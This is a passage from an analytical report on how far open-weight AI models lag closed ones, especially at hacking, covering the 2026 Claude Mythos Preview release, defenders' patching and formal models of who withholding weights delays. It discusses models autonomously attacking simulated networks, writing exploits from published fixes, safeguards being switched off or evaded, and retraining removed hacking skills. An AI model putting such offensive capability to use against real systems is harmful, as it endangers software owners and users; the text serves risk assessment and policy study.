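The longer figure fits the gap in points better. Open models were 8 points behind on average in 2026, and Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Four months is better read as the shortest lag the data don't clearly rule out than as the most likely lag.

Individual scores have wide uncertainty intervals. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model in April 2026, scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released three days after Kimi K2.6. Comparing two models within the same resample removes some, but not all, of this noise.

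Epoch AI thinks its method probably understates the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. The method also includes only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes do not release their best models.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, got a similar result with a different measure. It used METR's estimates of the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla also calculated that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. That seems unlikely, which suggests the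 growth rates are too uncertain for forecasting.

It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had widened since. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other groups' data, describes a gap that narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. These changes are no bigger than the difference Epoch AI's choice of rule makes within a single period.

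### The lag in hacking ability

General indexes mix skills that matter for misuse with many that don't. Hacking is the dangerous skill with the most separate estimates of the lag. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of AISI's newer range come from two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, pitched at levels from a technically minded beginner to an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

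The other kind is a simulated network that the model has to attack by itself from start to finish. The one AISI describes in most detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a stall could reflect poor long-term planning as much as a lack of hacking skill.

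Other estimates fall mostly within AISI's range:

| Source | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on several hacking tests combined | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of hacking tasks that models can complete | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag also depends on whether researchers count a model's best attempt or its average. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack The Last Ones once in ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI found that on average it got only to step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 would therefore count as having caught up with the first closed models to finish if researchers measured first success, but not if they measured reliability. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking skills, describes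 a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Every model it knew of scored zero on its hardest scenarios at the end of 2025, closed models began solving some in early 2026, and K3 did so by the middle of the year. But the closed models were still much better at turning partial progress into a completed attack.

An attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed may need only one success, and open models make repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. However, the extra runs would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step. AISI's networks also lacked active defenders, who might notice repeated attempts.

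The measured lag can depend heavily on how hard testers try to bring out each model's ability. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that the length of task models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag Lyptus was measuring. Giving one model a bigger budget than the other could easily produce a measured lag of zero or of more than a year.

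Testers try to treat the models equally, but this is difficult. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, without which its scores were 5–10% lower. As in the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI also switched off some of the newest closed models' safeguards. That is the right way to compare abilities, but the public can't use those models without the safeguards. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, so an open model that is four months behind may already be the more useful hacking tool for somebody who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

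### Which date to start from

Lag estimates nearly always compare public release dates, but both open and closed models exist before release. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Cottier guesses, for example, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 about seven months before publishing its paper. If leading developers still wait that long, open models lag the best private models by more than any of these figures.

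Developers of open-weight models also delay releasing weights. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Using the hosted release date instead would shorten K3's measured lag by 11 days. In August, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

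The dates used to measure the lag should depend on the purpose of the measurement. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. For that purpose, the lag should be measured from when defenders get access to the closed model to when anyone can download an equivalent. A developer could lengthen the preparation time by giving defenders early access, even if open models caught up no later.

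### Downloading a model and running it

A model with public weights is available to everyone in the sense that anyone can download the file, but most people couldn't run the best ones. The program needs to keep the weights in fast memory. For $N$ weights stored with $b$ bits each, that takes about

$$M=\frac{Nb}{8}$$

bytes, plus some working space. GPT-2 needs about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which an ordinary computer can manage. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight needs 16 gigabytes and fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, as much memory as 49 of those cards have together.

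Mozilla suggests running K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, although the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, say the minimum is eight of Nvidia's largest. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla calls such models open but says most people who have them cannot run them. Mozilla also compared the best open models of different sizes on Artificial Analysis's general index. The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the top model. The best one that fits on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, scored 40, about 23 points below. That GPU can be a data-centre chip that few individuals own. Inkling-Small, a recent small model, fits on one such chip but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what the gaming card has.

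In August 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag for home users. Models that fit on one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. For example, Qwen3-30B, which Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index, a level that closed models had passed 180 days earlier. It scored 71% on GPQA Diamond, which a closed model had beaten 236 days earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag on real work may be longer. The finding is also more than a year old, and the leading models have grown a good deal since.

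People without the hardware can rent it, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2, or pay a company that hosts open models. A hosting company could monitor its customers and cut them off, as a closed developer can, but those customers can go to another host. One person with a server can also sell access to many others, as with WormGPT. The hardware barrier therefore mainly hinders people who have little money and want to run a model privately, and does little against organised groups.

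### Why the lag is not the delay from withholding

It is tempting to treat the lag as the time that withholding gains. If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the public would have had them that day. Instead it had to wait until 4 November for an open model with the same score. But the delay that withholding causes is different for each actor and each task. For a particular actor who wants to do a particular thing, it is

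$$D=T_{\text{withheld}}-T_{\text{published}}$$

where each $T$ is the date on which the actor could first do it under that policy. Only one of the two dates ever happens. A criminal who can trick the hosted model into helping has it from launch day under either policy, so $D$ is close to zero. Somebody with only a gaming card could not have run Fable 5.1's weights if they were anything like the size of Kimi K3's. That person would have to wait for a small model in either case, though published weights might have helped someone produce one sooner. An intelligence agency may have its own model. A lag of 64 days describes none of them well.

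The lag was also measured while the leading developers were withholding their weights but selling hosted access and publishing some of their research. Open developers can study the papers, see what the hosted models can do and distil their outputs. If closed developers stopped selling access and publishing research, open models would probably take longer to catch up. If they released their weights, other developers could build on them, and later open models might also arrive sooner. The measured lag doesn't include the effect of either change. It also reflects factors unrelated to secrecy, such as the much smaller computing budgets of most open developers, which Epoch AI calls a huge handicap.

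The danger of open models depends on which crimes they can already help with, not on how far they lag behind closed ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model was six to seven months behind the leaders at hacking at the time.

To measure the effect of withholding weights, researchers would have to compare similar capabilities released under different policies: published weights, hosted access only, and no access. They would also have to record when particular groups, such as spammers or small companies, could first do a specific task under each policy. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 is a poor substitute. Copies took about 6 and 23 months, respectively, to reach people outside the companies that built them, but the two models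 differed enormously in cost as well as in release policy.

It would be more practical to compare skills within the same closed models. If blocking hacking requests slows the copying of that skill, as the Kimi K3 tests tentatively suggest, the lag should be longer for hacking than for general ability. The results so far conflict. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this prediction, at four months for general ability and six to seven for hacking, but the two figures come from different indexes and different parts of the year. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both at once and found the opposite, a lag of six months overall and four for hacking. Any difference could also come from how heavily each company trained its models on hacking.

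## The case of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private but normally sells the public hosted access to them. It limited access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before anyone else had a comparable model.

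### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious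 misuse, and that it would release models of this class once it had such safeguards.

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity to serve customers. A shortage would explain why Anthropic admitted so few customers, but not why it chose defenders or why it blocked hacking requests when it released a similar model in June. Security concerns and limited capacity may both have played a part.

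OpenAI published much of how it built GPT-2, and Leahy and the Brown students followed those methods. Anthropic disclosed so little about Mythos Preview that Nathan Lambert had to guess the model's size from its price, and rivals had to develop substitutes by their own methods. Outsiders could still examine a few flaws that Anthropic had described after the affected software's owners fixed them. Within weeks, two security companies used these flaws to argue that the model was less exceptional than it seemed.

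### Whether other models could find the same flaws

AISLE sells a system that uses various developers' models to search software for flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight models, most of them open-weight, the short passages of code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. All eight detected the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a small model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to detect. One open-weight model explained it fully, but another classified the code as secure.

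On 9 April, Fort added a test that a reader had suggested, using the FreeBSD passage after its developers had corrected it. The models still reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms are the main reason why recognising a flaw in a chosen passage is easier than finding one in a whole program. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of passages contain a flaw, and that a model flags a fraction $s$ of the faulty passages and a fraction $f$ of the sound ones. The share of its warnings that are correct is

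$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one passage in 1,000 is faulty and the model catches every flaw but also flags 10% of sound passages, only about 1% of its warnings are correct. Somebody has to check the other 99%. A passage chosen because it contains a flaw removes this problem entirely. (The corrected FreeBSD code was an unusually hard test, since it still looked much like the faulty version, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.)

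Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the models could do unaided, because he had given them the right passage and often a hint. But he argued that a good system can narrow the search and check the warnings, so many cheap models searching everywhere will find more than a single highly capable model would if it had to guess where to look.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. Vidoc ran an open-source programming agent with two closed models that anyone could pay to use, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The model divided a file into sections, and a separate agent examined each section and could consult the rest of the code. Vidoc chose the file but did not tell the agents which lines were faulty.

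| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, an encryption library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | Partial | Partial |

Each file cost less than $30 to scan. At close to that price, scanning a program with 10,000 files would cost nearly $300,000, not including the cost of checking the warnings.

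swelljoe (2026), in *Will It Mythos?*, also found that recognition was common. Several models could identify each of nine flaws that Mythos had found when he pointed them at the right place. He made that a condition for including a flaw in his benchmark, which then requires models to search without directions.

AISLE's record of finding previously unknown flaws is better evidence for Fort's position than his test on isolated passages. The most direct comparison comes from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, whose lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Fort says in the online debate *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE later found six more. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he claims that his system matches Mythos at finding new flaws in well-protected software.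 The curl result supports this claim, but it comes from a single program, and AISLE may have searched longer or spent more.

Neither company tested whether its models could turn the flaws into working attacks, the skill in which Mythos Preview was most unusual. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and put the model seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI found no comparable evidence of a leap in finding flaws. But a model that can build an attack can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which may be why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms.

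AISLE and Vidoc therefore gave defenders good reason to start searching for vulnerabilities with the models they already had, but did not show that the public already had everything Anthropic was withholding.

### When substitutes arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days after the Mythos announcement. The table lists GPT-5.5 and later releases, with any available results on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack.

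| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Hacking result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, hosted | Early version: 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 attacks completed. Partners' version: 6 of 10 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | The public, hosted | 2 of 10 completed |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The public, hosted, with hacking requests blocked | – |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted users, hosted | Modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests |
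| June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, open-weight | 11 steps on average |
| By July | GPT-5.6 | Hosted, with some abilities restricted | Above Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |
| Late July | Kimi K3 | Anyone, open-weight | 17 steps on average, 1 of 10 completed |
| By October | GLM-5.3 | Anyone, open-weight | 6 to 7 months behind closed models on a hacking index |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone, open-weight | 81.0% on Moonshot's own test |

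In May, Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* concluded that GPT-5.5 was essentially tied with Mythos Preview on every hacking test that both had taken, at about a quarter of the price per token. That analysis used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes. Glasswing partners had a stronger version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, that version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

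OpenAI therefore had a public model as good as the early version in just over two weeks. It didn't pass the partners' version until about July, and then only on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic had expected many other companies to develop such models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, but at least one did so in about three.

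Anthropic itself released Fable 5 for general use 63 days after the announcement, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 gave ordinary programmers most of what they had been waiting for, but its filters were meant to stop them from using it to hack. Anyone who wanted a model that would hack without restrictions still had to qualify as a defender, get around a closed model's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model.

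Open-weight models have been slower to catch up. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Semgrep, which makes code-checking software, found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at detecting one common kind of flaw, but its co-founder told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks.

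Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, but UK AISI and CAISI found in a joint test that it was still well behind the best American models. Four public closed models had already completed The Last Ones. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 did so in one. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 but less than half the average of the leading American models.

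The institutes called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They also started the model inside the simulated network, so it did not have to break in first.

K3's single success is weak evidence that it had caught up even with the early version of Mythos Preview. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of one success or none in ten attempts, so the success counts barely distinguish the two models. Their average progress suggests that K3 was behind, at 17 steps to the early version's 22. A model with a 60% success rate, like the partners' version, would do as badly as K3 only about 0.2% of the time. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also judged K3 to be solidly behind Mythos Preview and put the gap at three months or more.

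GLM-5.3 probably did not close the gap with Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's report of 16 October is March or April, around the time of the Mythos announcement. But researchers usually count back from a model's release, which would give an earlier date and a lower level of capability.

Kimi K3.1 Pro might have matched Mythos Preview if Moonshot had not limited its hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. On Moonshot's own test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, and anyone who downloads the weights and has suitable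 data can train the missing skill back in.

By early December, an open-weight model had probably matched Mythos Preview in general ability, since K3.1 Pro equalled the later Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index 211 days after the April announcement. No published test appears to show an open-weight model matching the partners' version of Mythos Preview at hacking. The closest result is K3's single completed attack in July, which counts as a match only if one success is enough.

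### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

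Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase shows that defenders were using the time, but not that they needed Mythos Preview, because spending on the search for flaws also rose sharply. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available.

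Open-source software was a harder problem. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself, but many of them rely on volunteers to fix what it finds. The May figures below are from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures are from Anthropic's public dashboard.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
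| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number still unfixed rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers fixed 532 in those 164 days. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if nobody reported another flaw.

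That figure is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without an announcement, and 3,225 of the reports went out without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. The November totals also include discoveries by other Claude models. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once maintainers release a correction, even if most users have not installed it.

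Checking takes a lot of the time. Six outside security firms reproduce suspected flaws, judge their severity and write reports. By November, Anthropic had put only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws through this kind of review, and about 94% of those reviewed were real. But the models' severity ratings tended to be too high. In May, reviewers had agreed with only 62% of the high or critical ratings. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, points out that maintainers may also know that attackers cannot reach the faulty code or that somebody has already reported the flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

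In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the May figures, complaining that defenders had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust its numbers without details. The dashboard partly addresses his complaint about details. It describes each flaw once the agreed period of secrecy is over. Until then, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that outsiders can later use to check that Anthropic hasn't changed its account. But the dashboard covers only open-source software, and most of the partners' 10,000 discoveries were in their own products.

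Access to the model widened gradually. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A US government directive then temporarily interrupted access by barring foreign nationals from using the model. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, and any qualifying security team could apply. Until then, a hospital or small company outside Glasswing benefited mainly when its suppliers fixed their software, and only if it installed the updates.

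### The dispute over preparation time

After the April announcement, some commentators argued that open-weight models had become too dangerous to allow. Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had said the same about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that the alarm had passed both times. He thought critics were wrong to assume a fixed gap between open and closed models, and to treat a specific worry about hacking as a reason to restrict open models in general. He also argued that a country that banned them would lose its influence over the technology while other countries kept building them.

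He also argued that few attackers could afford to run such a model, which by his rough guess would need around 100 H100s, at about $10,000 a day. That price would deter someone renting all the chips alone, but a hosting company can divide the cost among many customers. Running an open model can be very cheap, as AISI's simulated attacks with DeepSeek V4 Pro showed, though that model was much weaker than Mythos Preview.

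Open models usually take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, a delay Lambert called a "total blessing". He acknowledged that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears, but was unsure how much defenders could repair during a few months of private access.

The comparison with 2019 is weaker for hacking than for fake news because there was more evidence of danger in 2026. OpenAI had to guess how people would misuse GPT-2, and found little sign of misuse. In 2026, software owners confirmed thousands of the flaws that Anthropic's models found, and government testers watched models take over simulated networks. This evidence does not show how much damage criminals would have done if Mythos Preview had been generally available. GPT-5.5 was publicly available from April without causing a catastrophe, although it too had safeguards.

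AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders have less time as the lag shrinks. When Anthropic announced the restriction, the independent developer Simon Willison similarly thought that the risks were credible and that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

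The lag between closed and open models can shrink without open models getting closer in ability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The midpoint of its estimates of the lag also fell, from eight months to five and a half. An eight-month lag at the older doubling rate and a five-and-a-half-month lag at the newer one both leave open models with roughly half the ability of closed ones. But maintainers need time to write and test fixes, so losing two or three months matters to them even if the gap in ability stays the same.

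Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox. Defenders therefore have to find flaws first and deliver the fixes quickly.

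## Formal models of who is delayed by withholding

Nobody can observe how long each actor would have waited for a capability under the opposite policy, so formal models assign each kind of actor a probability of having it anyway by a given date. This makes Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession precise. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the formal models can't settle whether to withhold a particular language model's weights. They are more useful for identifying which facts an argument about withholding depends on.

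### Marginal risk

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe list three ways an attacker could get unpublished knowledge: discovering it, getting it from another attacker, or waiting for another researcher to publish it. They think a developer should ignore the third when deciding whether to publish, because if each developer publishes on the grounds that a rival soon will, they all publish. They suggest that a developer instead ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

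An attacker also has to be able to use what it gets. Weights are most helpful to actors who can't afford to train a model, while code helps people with modest skills. A new idea helps strong researchers who would not have thought of it themselves.

Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and people can adopt it. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and many users then install the fix automatically. But criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expected publication to help defenders less in AI than in computer security. They wrote in 2020, before language models became good at finding software flaws. Defences against that kind of misuse are comparatively easy to distribute.

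Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned similar questions into a procedure for estimating marginal risk. This is the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as web search. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
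3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves and found that open-weight image models posed a considerable marginal risk, because people were already using them to make sexual images of specific people without consent, and the programs could run on a laptop. The marginal risk for finding software flaws was low, because attackers had long had automated tools and there was no evidence that they had succeeded with open-weight models.

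The second judgement relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look weaker in 2026, when an open-weight model can turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which anyone could already download. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks but left the other models as they were, so the comparison probably overstated what releasing gpt-oss would add. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what is already available.

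Comparing each new model only with those already available can make a dangerous trend look harmless. If each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, fifteen releases more than double it, although each adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say whether they are comparing their model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

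*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks allowed the companies to weaken their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that this leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

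Despite these objections, a developer still needs the comparison with substitutes to estimate what its own decision will change. But if all developers use its result as a rule for deciding what to publish, the least cautious one sets the standard for the rest.

### Substitution rates

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the comparison a mathematical form. Each actor $i$ gets an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a random time $T_i$. Commey assumes that an actor still without one always has the same chance of getting it in the next week, however long it has waited. If this happens at a rate of $\lambda_i$ a year, the probability that the actor still lacks a substitute after $t$ years is

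$$P(T_i>t)=e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

and the average wait is $1/\lambda_i$ years. A rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years, and a rate of 1.5 means eight months. When an actor has several independent routes, their rates add up. For example, an agency with a rate of 0.7 for distillation, 0.5 for training its own model and 0.3 for theft has a total rate of 1.5.

If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the model at once. Release therefore adds something only for actors who would otherwise still lack a substitute. If the capability is worth $q_i$ to actor $i$, the expected addition at time $t$ is

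$$\Delta C_i(t)=q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

The table gives this for an adversary and a defender one year later, when the capability is equally useful to both ($q=1$). The first row is Commey's example, and the second swaps the rates.

| Who finds substitutes faster | Adversary's rate | Defender's rate | Release adds for adversary | Release adds for defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
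| Adversary | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

In the first case, release gives the adversary about 3.7 times as much as it gives the defender. This case might describe a small criminal group attacking a technology company that has its own models. The second might describe an intelligence agency attacking a hospital, where withholding mainly delays the hospital.

The result depends on the date as well as the rates. With the rates in the first row, release adds 0.98 for the adversary and 0.88 for the defender after one month, since hardly anyone would have found a substitute by then. The result also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. In another of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the adversary. Release then adds 0.68 for the adversary and 0.61 for the defender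 after a year.

### People who would not look for a substitute

Commey treats opportunists separately from sophisticated adversaries. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get but cannot build, steal or distill one. Their rate of acquiring the capability without release is close to zero, so release gives them nearly its full value. At a rate of 0.05, release adds 0.95 of that value after a year.

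This is a serious problem for the argument that withholding is pointless because skilled adversaries will get the capability anyway. When opportunists are added to the second row of the table, where that argument looks strongest, release adds 0.22 for the sophisticated adversary, 0.95 for the opportunists and 0.82 for the defender. If a unit of capability does as much harm when either attacker has it as it does good when the defender has it, release adds 1.17 of harm and 0.82 of good. Withholding is then the better policy, although it barely affects the sophisticated adversary.

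The real weights need not be equal, of course. Commey compares

$$\phi_D\,\Delta C_D \quad\text{with}\quad \phi_S\,\Delta C_S+\phi_O\,\Delta C_O+I$$

where $\phi_D$ is the good that defenders do with each unit of capability, and $\phi_S$ and $\phi_O$ are the harm that sophisticated adversaries and opportunists do with it. $I$ is the cost of being unable to take the weights back. A large group of opportunists who each do little damage could matter less than one capable agency, or more.

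However, a rate near zero is hard to defend when other developers publish comparable models, because a single publisher supplies everyone. Suppose that a downloadable substitute appears at a rate of 2 a year, for an average wait of six months. That adds 2 to every actor's rate and multiplies every gain at one year by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The opportunists' gain falls from 0.95 to 0.13, and the defender's from 0.82 to 0.11. The opportunists still gain most from release, but withholding prevents much less at one year. At three months, their gain would still be 0.60. Withholding can therefore keep a capability from opportunists only briefly when open-weight developers are close behind.

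### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give selected defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and publish the weights later. This early access gives defenders a head start only if they put a defence in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

Suppose that defenders complete a defence at rate $\mu$, adversaries find a substitute at rate $\lambda$, and the developer publishes after $\tau$ years. The probability that defenders finish in a short interval $dt$ around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}dt$, and the probability that adversaries still lack a substitute is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives the probability that defenders finish first:

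$$\int_0^{\tau}\mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\Big(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\Big)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders win a race with no deadline, and the term in brackets lowers that chance to account for the public release.

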